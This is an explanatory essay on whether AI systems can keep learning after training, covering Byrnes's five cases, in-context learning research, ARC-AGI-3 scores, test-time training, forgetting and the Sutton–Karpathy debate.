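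## Whether a single training run could produce a general learner

Whether people, an automated search or other AI systems design a learning algorithm, someone eventually has to run it. They can stop the run and release the result, as companies do with language models, or let it continue for as long as the system is in use. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares these options by asking how a system could keep expanding its web of concepts without limit, so that it could develop the ideas it needs to answer a question nobody has considered.

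### Five ways to keep building knowledge

Byrnes's five cases differ in where a model's starting knowledge comes from and in what adds to it later.

| Case | Starting knowledge | What adds knowledge later | Byrnes's view in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whatever the system has learned so far | The original learning algorithm, which never stops | Very plausible, and how people learn |
| 2 | None, so each new version starts from scratch | The trained model alone | How evolution made the brain, but too slow for developers |
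| 3 | A copy of the previous version's knowledge | The trained model alone | Plausible, but people would design most of it |
| 4 | A knowledge base that people built | The trained model alone | Again mostly human design |
| 5 | A knowledge base that training built | The trained model alone | Possible but unlikely |

Case 3 avoids the months of relearning that make Case 2 slow. Byrnes thinks it works only if people design a separate store for the knowledge, so they can move it from one version to the next. One reader objected that a simulated genome could include an instruction to copy pieces of a parent's learned brain into its offspring. Byrnes replied that the search would have to distinguish the pieces that held knowledge from those that did the learning, perhaps by scrambling parts of the brain to see what broke. If it misclassified a faulty piece of the learning algorithm as knowledge,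 it would keep copying the fault.

Only Cases 1 and 5 need no more than one training run, and in Case 1 that run never ends. Byrnes compares a person whose learning algorithm had switched off to an amnesiac, unable to follow a conversation because that requires constantly updating what one knows.

In Case 5, the training run produces a model that already understands a great deal and can extend that understanding by itself. Byrnes knows of no animal like this, because he thinks newborns have no knowledge, but he accepts that such a model could exist. One example would be a program that simulated an adult's brain from a detailed scan. The program would also keep changing its own simulated synapses, so in this example the two cases differ mainly in whether the learning algorithm is inside or outside the trained model.

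### Why a finished model might not keep learning

One of Byrnes's two objections to Case 5 concerns incentives. Suppose developers train a model to read a biology textbook and answer questions about it. The model can succeed by learning from the book or by already knowing biology, and the more it already knows, the less it gains from reading well. Developers can easily reward knowledge alone by taking the book away, which is roughly how GPT-3 was trained. Byrnes couldn't see how to reward learning alone. Evolution avoided this problem because the genome is too small to hold many answers, but a Case 5 model has to start out with terabytes of them.

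Byrnes also objected that developers would have to solve the central problem of AGI twice. During training, gradient descent builds understanding in the weights. After release, a completely different process, which nobody designed, would have to build it in the activations. He doubted that a successor to GPT-3 would become AGI, but thought that if one did, it would probably be by continuing to update its weights.

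The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Byrnes that this was too closely based on the neural networks of the time. He saw no reason a trained model couldn't eventually change its own weights, as a brain does. Training would then resemble evolution because it would shape the network's large-scale organisation, such as which layers handle vision and which handle language, and perhaps the rule the network later used to update itself.

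But Ngo agreed with Byrnes that it would be strange to have two separate systems for the same kind of knowledge. A model that learned English in training and French after release would store the two languages in entirely different ways. If it read a correction to something it had learned in training, the original error would still be in its weights. Ngo therefore expected AGI to edit its weights while in use. He wanted to know whether it would do this by ordinary gradient descent with smaller steps or by a new rule learned in training, and he thought the new rule was more likely.

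Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, was less convinced that the weights had to change. He suggested that a model could write what it learned to an external memory and read it back later, or that developers could update the weights every few days instead of continuously. Byrnes had argued that nobody can learn linear algebra without changing their synapses, because it has too many new concepts that build on one another. Shah answered that few people could build up such a body of ideas without paper either, and they still count as intelligent.

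Byrnes replied that storing information isn't enough. Someone who takes a job repairing bicycles soon knows thousands of connected things, such as what a loose chain looks like, how it feels to the rider and how to click it back onto the gear. Each comes to mind when it is relevant, without a search. Notes have to be searched, and the more there are, the harder it is to notice the one that matters. This is a real limitation, but a model that searches its notes quickly and well would lose less.

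In 2024, Google ran a test close to the textbook test on its model Gemini 1.5. With its weights fixed, the model read a grammar, a dictionary and about 400 example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model couldn't have known Kalamang already, because there is almost none online. It then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material, though it did worse in the other direction. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all of this kind of benefit came from the example sentences rather than the grammar's explanations. So a model can learn a surprising amount from a book without changing its weights, but this is weaker evidence that it can learn as a student does, by understanding an explanation and applying it.

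### How predicting text can teach a model to learn

Gemini could learn from the book at all because pre-training partly solves the incentive problem. The quantity that pre-training reduces is the model's total surprise at each token, given everything before it:

$$L=-\sum_t \log_2 p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Much of what makes a document predictable is specific to that document. Suppose the heroine of a new novel has an invented surname, which costs the model 30 bits of surprise whenever it can't see the name coming. Over 50 appearances, a model that relied only on its weights would accumulate 1,500 bits. A model that could pick up the name from the page might need only 2 bits for each later appearance, for a total of

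$$30+49\times2=128\ \text{bits}.$$

When an author makes up a name, a model can't know it in advance and has to learn it from the text. Text is full of such details, including characters' motives, a program's variable names and the notation in a proof. Gradient descent therefore favours weights that let the model learn from what it is reading, even though nobody specified this as a goal.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues identified one of the simplest circuits that does this. Its first part labels each token with the token before it. Its second part finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. In small networks, these circuits formed quite suddenly early in training, just as the networks became much better at using their context.

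#### Attention as a step of gradient descent

Copying a name is a very limited kind of learning. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that the same mechanism can fit a rule to examples. In an *attention* layer, each token produces a key, a value and a query. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, then adds up those tokens' values, weighting each by how well its key matches.

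Suppose a network sees the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and has to say what goes with 4. The rule is to double the number, so the answer is 8. An ordinary learner could guess that $y=wx$, start with $w=0$, and take one step of gradient descent on half the squared error. With a step size of 0.05, this gives

$$w=0.05\,(1\times2+2\times4+3\times6)=1.4,$$

so the learner predicts $1.4\times4=5.6$.

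Now let an attention layer use each $x$ as a key, 0.05 times each $y$ as a value, and the number 4 as the query. The match between a key and the query is their product, so the layer's output is

$$0.05\,\big[2\,(1\times4)+4\,(2\times4)+6\,(3\times4)\big]=5.6.$$

The two answers are the same because the sums contain the same terms in a different order. A second layer can take a second step, which brings the prediction to 7.28, and a third layer can bring it to 7.78. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and $w$ exists only implicitly in its activations.

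Von Oswald and colleagues showed that the weights could be set this way by hand, and that a one-layer network trained on many such problems learned nearly the same solution. Deeper networks did somewhat better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to rescale the inputs.

These networks used a simplified form of attention and were trained only on regression problems. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues questioned whether the result applies to real language models. A gradient step averaged over a set of examples doesn't depend on their order, but language models often give different answers when the order changes. The regression networks show that training can put a learning algorithm inside a frozen network, but not that language models use this particular one.

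A 2025 result applies to a wider range of networks. Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google looked at what happens when an attention layer passes its output to the next layer, which multiplies it by a set of weights $W$. Let $a$ be that output without the context, and $a+\Delta$ the output with it. Then

$$W(a+\Delta)=\Big(W+\frac{(W\Delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}\Big)a.$$

Reading the context thus has the same effect on this step as making a small edit to the weights and leaving out the context. This makes Byrnes's two processes seem less different. But the equation holds for any $\Delta$, including one that makes the answer worse, so it doesn't explain why models learn well. The edit also differs for each token and disappears when the context is removed.

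#### Which data produce the ability, and when it fades

Whether a network learns from its context depends heavily on its training data. In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters followed by one without a label. In some sequences, the last character had already appeared several times, so the network could copy its label from the context. In others, the network had to remember the label from earlier training.

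Networks learned to use the context when characters came in bursts, as names do in a news story, and when there were very many kinds of character, most of them rare. When there were few kinds, the networks memorised the labels instead. They learned to do both when character frequencies followed roughly the same pattern as word frequencies in natural language. Recurrent networks of similar size never learned to use the context from the same data, so the architecture matters too.

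Networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn from context as training continues. Aaditya Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that this happened on similar tasks, even though training error kept falling. By then the networks had seen each character often enough to store its label in their weights. The loss is what Byrnes's incentive objection predicts. A penalty on large weights made the ability last longer, much as a small genome favours learning over storage.

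In a 2025 paper, the same group revised the explanation. The strategy that replaced in-context learning was a mixture, in which the network retrieved a label from its weights but still needed that label to appear somewhere in the context. The two strategies shared some components, so each helped the other develop before they competed. The researchers also found training data that made in-context learning last.

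Large language models probably avoid the problem because they train on most documents only a few times, and new documents keep introducing new names and facts. So the incentive objection holds for a model that can memorise its training data, but is much weaker for one that trains on trillions of varied tokens. The problem may return if developers run out of new text and repeat what they have.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

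ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, tests how well systems learn in situations they haven't seen. It consists of small games played on coloured grids without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it, and later levels add complications. The score depends partly on how many actions a system takes compared with people, so it rewards learning quickly.

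People can solve all of the games. The best AI model at the benchmark's release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Scores then rose very fast:

| Model | Date | Software around the model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Standard | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
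| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | With OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

The last two scores come from the same model on the same day. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The 99.9% comes from a version of the test software that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. A system playing a long game produces far more text than it can usefully keep in context, so what it keeps, shortens or discards matters a great deal.

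These results are strong evidence against the idea that frozen models can only repeat what they learned in training. The games used for the official scores aren't public, and a model can't play them efficiently without working out their rules as it goes. Byrnes's doubts about GPT-3's ability to figure things out don't apply to the models of 2026, at least over a few hours of play.

The 37-point difference also supports Shah's view that an AI's ability to learn depends partly on what surrounds the network. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* similarly argues that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it never changes.

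But the benchmark doesn't measure lasting learning, such as whether the model could still play a game a month later or whether the hundredth game was easier for it than the first. Each game also involves little to learn. A player could probably fit the rules of one game on a page, whereas a bicycle mechanic couldn't write down a year's experience. And developers can train models on the public games, so some of the improvement may come from models learning to explore games of this kind.

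A test of lasting learning would give a system one long series of related tasks without ever resetting it. The system would pass if it needed less and less time for new tasks while staying good at the old ones. Employers expect this of new staff, but a model could score 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 without being able to do it.

### Changing the weights after release

The obvious way to make a model's learning last is to keep training it on the data it processes in use, but this can erase older abilities. Gradient descent changes any weights it can to reduce the current error, including those that older abilities depend on. Researchers call the resulting loss *catastrophic forgetting*. For example, a network that has learned English may lose it when trained only on French, unlike a child who learns French as a second language.

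#### Test-time training

One group of methods, *test-time training*, changes the weights while the model works on a problem. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues tried this on the original ARC puzzles, which show a few pairs of coloured grids and ask for the missing half of another pair. For each puzzle, they followed these steps:

1. Hide the answer to one of the example pairs, so that it becomes a practice question, and do the same for each of the others.

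2. Make more practice questions by rotating and reflecting the grids or changing their colours.

3. Train a small set of extra weights on these questions, then attempt the real one.

4. Throw the extra weights away before the next puzzle.

A model with 8 billion parameters solved 53% of the puzzles this way, up to six times as many as without the extra training. Later models have scored far higher, but the experiment showed that changing a model's weights can help it solve puzzles that it doesn't solve by reading the examples alone. The method avoided forgetting by keeping none of the weight changes.

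A design from December 2025 goes further. Arnuv Tandon and colleagues built a language model that trains itself on a document while reading it. The model reads a block of text $x_t$, measures its own prediction error $L$, and adjusts some of its weights before reading the next block. An outer loop chooses the starting weights so that these adjustments are as useful as possible:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\nabla L(\theta_t;x_t),\qquad \min_{\theta_0}\ \sum_t L(\theta_t;x_t).$$

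This applies the idea behind MAML, the meta-learning algorithm described earlier, to a stream of text. The score for each block uses the weights from before the model trained on that block, so the model can't improve its score by memorising the block.

The 3-billion-parameter model's predictions improved with longer documents as much as those of a standard transformer, which attends to every earlier token. At 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times faster than the transformer, because it stored the earlier text in a fixed number of weights instead of a growing cache. But it was much worse at finding one exact detail in a long text, as we would expect from a memory closer to Karpathy's hazy recollection.

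The design weakens Byrnes's objection about solving the problem twice, because gradient descent does the learning both before and after release. Ngo expected something similar, but with a new update rule, whereas this model uses an ordinary one from a specially prepared starting point. Tandon and colleagues tested it within single documents, so they haven't shown that it could keep learning for months without losing its general abilities.

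#### Memory at several speeds

Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google (2025) proposed *Nested Learning*, which treats a network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. A standard language model has only two speeds, since its activations change with every token and its weights never change after release. Their model, Hope, adds several blocks of weights that update at speeds in between, each on its own schedule. For example, one block might update every 16 tokens and pick up something new at once, while another updates every million tokens and keeps only what continues to be useful. Hope can also learn to modify its own update rule, which is closer to Ngo's bet.

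Byrnes described human memory similarly in a reply to another reader. The hippocampus can store an event after a single experience, and later replays it until the slower-learning neocortex has absorbed what is worth keeping.

A version of Hope with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 57.2% on a set of language and common-sense tests. A transformer of the same size averaged 52.3%, and Titans, an earlier design from the same group, averaged 56.8%. Titans therefore already had most of Hope's advantage over the transformer. These tests also measure general language ability more than the ability to keep learning, so the results mainly show that building in several learning speeds doesn't harm general language ability.

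Jessy Lin and colleagues tested forgetting more directly in 2025. They used a model with a large bank of memory slots, of which each token consults only a few. To teach the model new facts, they changed just the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text did. They then measured how far the model's score fell on a set of general questions it had been able to answer before:

| Method | Fall in score on older knowledge |
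|---|---|
| Retrain all the weights | 89% |
| Train a small set of extra weights | 71% |
| Change only the relevant memory slots | 11% |

The model learned the new facts equally well with the memory slots. Updating a network therefore doesn't have to cause forgetting, and confining each change to a small part of the network greatly reduces it. But an 11% loss every week would soon add up, and isolated facts are easier to separate from one another than the interconnected ideas that Byrnes has in mind.

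#### Learning overnight

Karpathy told Patel that he thinks of his day as filling something like a context window, and of sleep as emptying it by distilling part of it into the weights of his brain. Language models have no such phase in which they review what happened, think about it and turn it into practice material. He suggested that each person could have their own small set of changed weights on top of a shared model.

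Patel wondered whether lasting memory might emerge without developers designing it, as in-context learning did, if reinforcement learning rewarded a model for success across many sessions. The model might learn to write itself useful notes or choose its own training data. Karpathy was doubtful, because a model starts every session with the same weights and an empty context. His doubt is reasonable if the model has nowhere to store what it learns. If developers give it storage that persists between sessions, Patel's proposal becomes a normal training problem, though a slow one, because each reward may arrive only after weeks of work.

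Learning after release also makes safety testing less reliable. A company can test a frozen model before releasing it and know that customers will get the same weights. If the weights keep changing, the model in use months later is no longer quite the one that was tested, and thousands of copies with different customers may have changed in different ways.

### Sutton's case for one learner

The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks developers should drop the separate training phase. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, including the method of learning from prediction errors that later helped to explain dopamine. Patel interviewed him in September 2025 and summarises his position in *Richard Sutton*. Sutton argues that language models can't learn on the job and that making them bigger won't change this, so developers will need a new architecture that learns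 continually. An agent with that architecture could learn everything as it goes along, as all animals do, which would make current methods obsolete.

Part of Sutton's argument is about goals. A language model learns to predict what a person would say, but it gets no feedback afterwards on whether saying it was a good idea. A reinforcement learner acts, observes the consequences and gets a reward, so it has a standard for correcting itself as long as it runs. Sutton also thinks that animals do most of this learning without imitation or teaching. He told Patel that understanding a squirrel would get someone most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

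He has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore only an approximation that the agent has to keep revising. This is a better argument for Case 1 than the comparison with animals, because it applies even to a model that starts with an enormous amount of knowledge, just as a new employee with an excellent education still has to learn how a particular office works.

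Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The published evidence mostly concerns a different problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. Ordinary networks got about 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the two-thousandth, which was no better than a much simpler model. Continual backprop prevents this decline by regularly resetting a few of the units that contribute least. The experiment is good evidence that a network can keep learning over thousands of tasks, but it didn't test whether the network could still do the old ones.

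Karpathy's response to Sutton, which he repeated to Patel, is that animals don't learn everything from scratch with a single algorithm. They have an outer loop too, which he illustrated with the newborn zebra, and he thinks much of what looks like learning in a young animal is its brain maturing. He would be delighted if one algorithm could learn everything from the internet, but he isn't sure such an algorithm exists.

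He also thinks reinforcement learning is a poor way to learn most things and that people use it mainly for motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop. In the usual method, a model might make a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem, of which three reach the right answer. Training then makes every step in those three more likely, including the wrong turns. Karpathy compares this to sucking supervision "through a straw". When 3% of attempts succeed, the result of each one carries on average only about

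$$-0.03\log_2 0.03-0.97\log_2 0.97\approx0.2\ \text{bits}$$

of information, even if the attempt took thousands of tokens. A person would instead go back over the solution and work out which parts had been a good idea.

This criticism applies more to how companies train language models than to what Sutton proposes. His learner would have a value function, which gives it feedback at every step. It would also learn to predict what its actions do, so it could learn from an action whether or not it led to a reward, as a squirrel learns about branches by falling off one.

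The point about starting from nothing is harder for Sutton to answer. Suppose a task on a website takes ten correct actions in a row, and an untrained agent has a 1 in 100 chance of getting each one right. It will succeed once in $10^{20}$ attempts. A pre-trained agent that gets each action right 80% of the time will succeed about once in nine. An untrained agent that was curious about what buttons do would do better than blind guessing, but it would need a great deal of experience to use a website as well as a model that has read millions of pages about websites.

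Karpathy is right that animals are not evidence for learning everything from scratch, but this doesn't show that a machine couldn't learn that way. Evolution had to supply a good starting point because every animal begins life without what its parents learned. Developers can copy a trained system in full, so a learner of Sutton's kind would have to go through its long, clumsy early training only once. They could also shorten that training by starting from a pre-trained language model.
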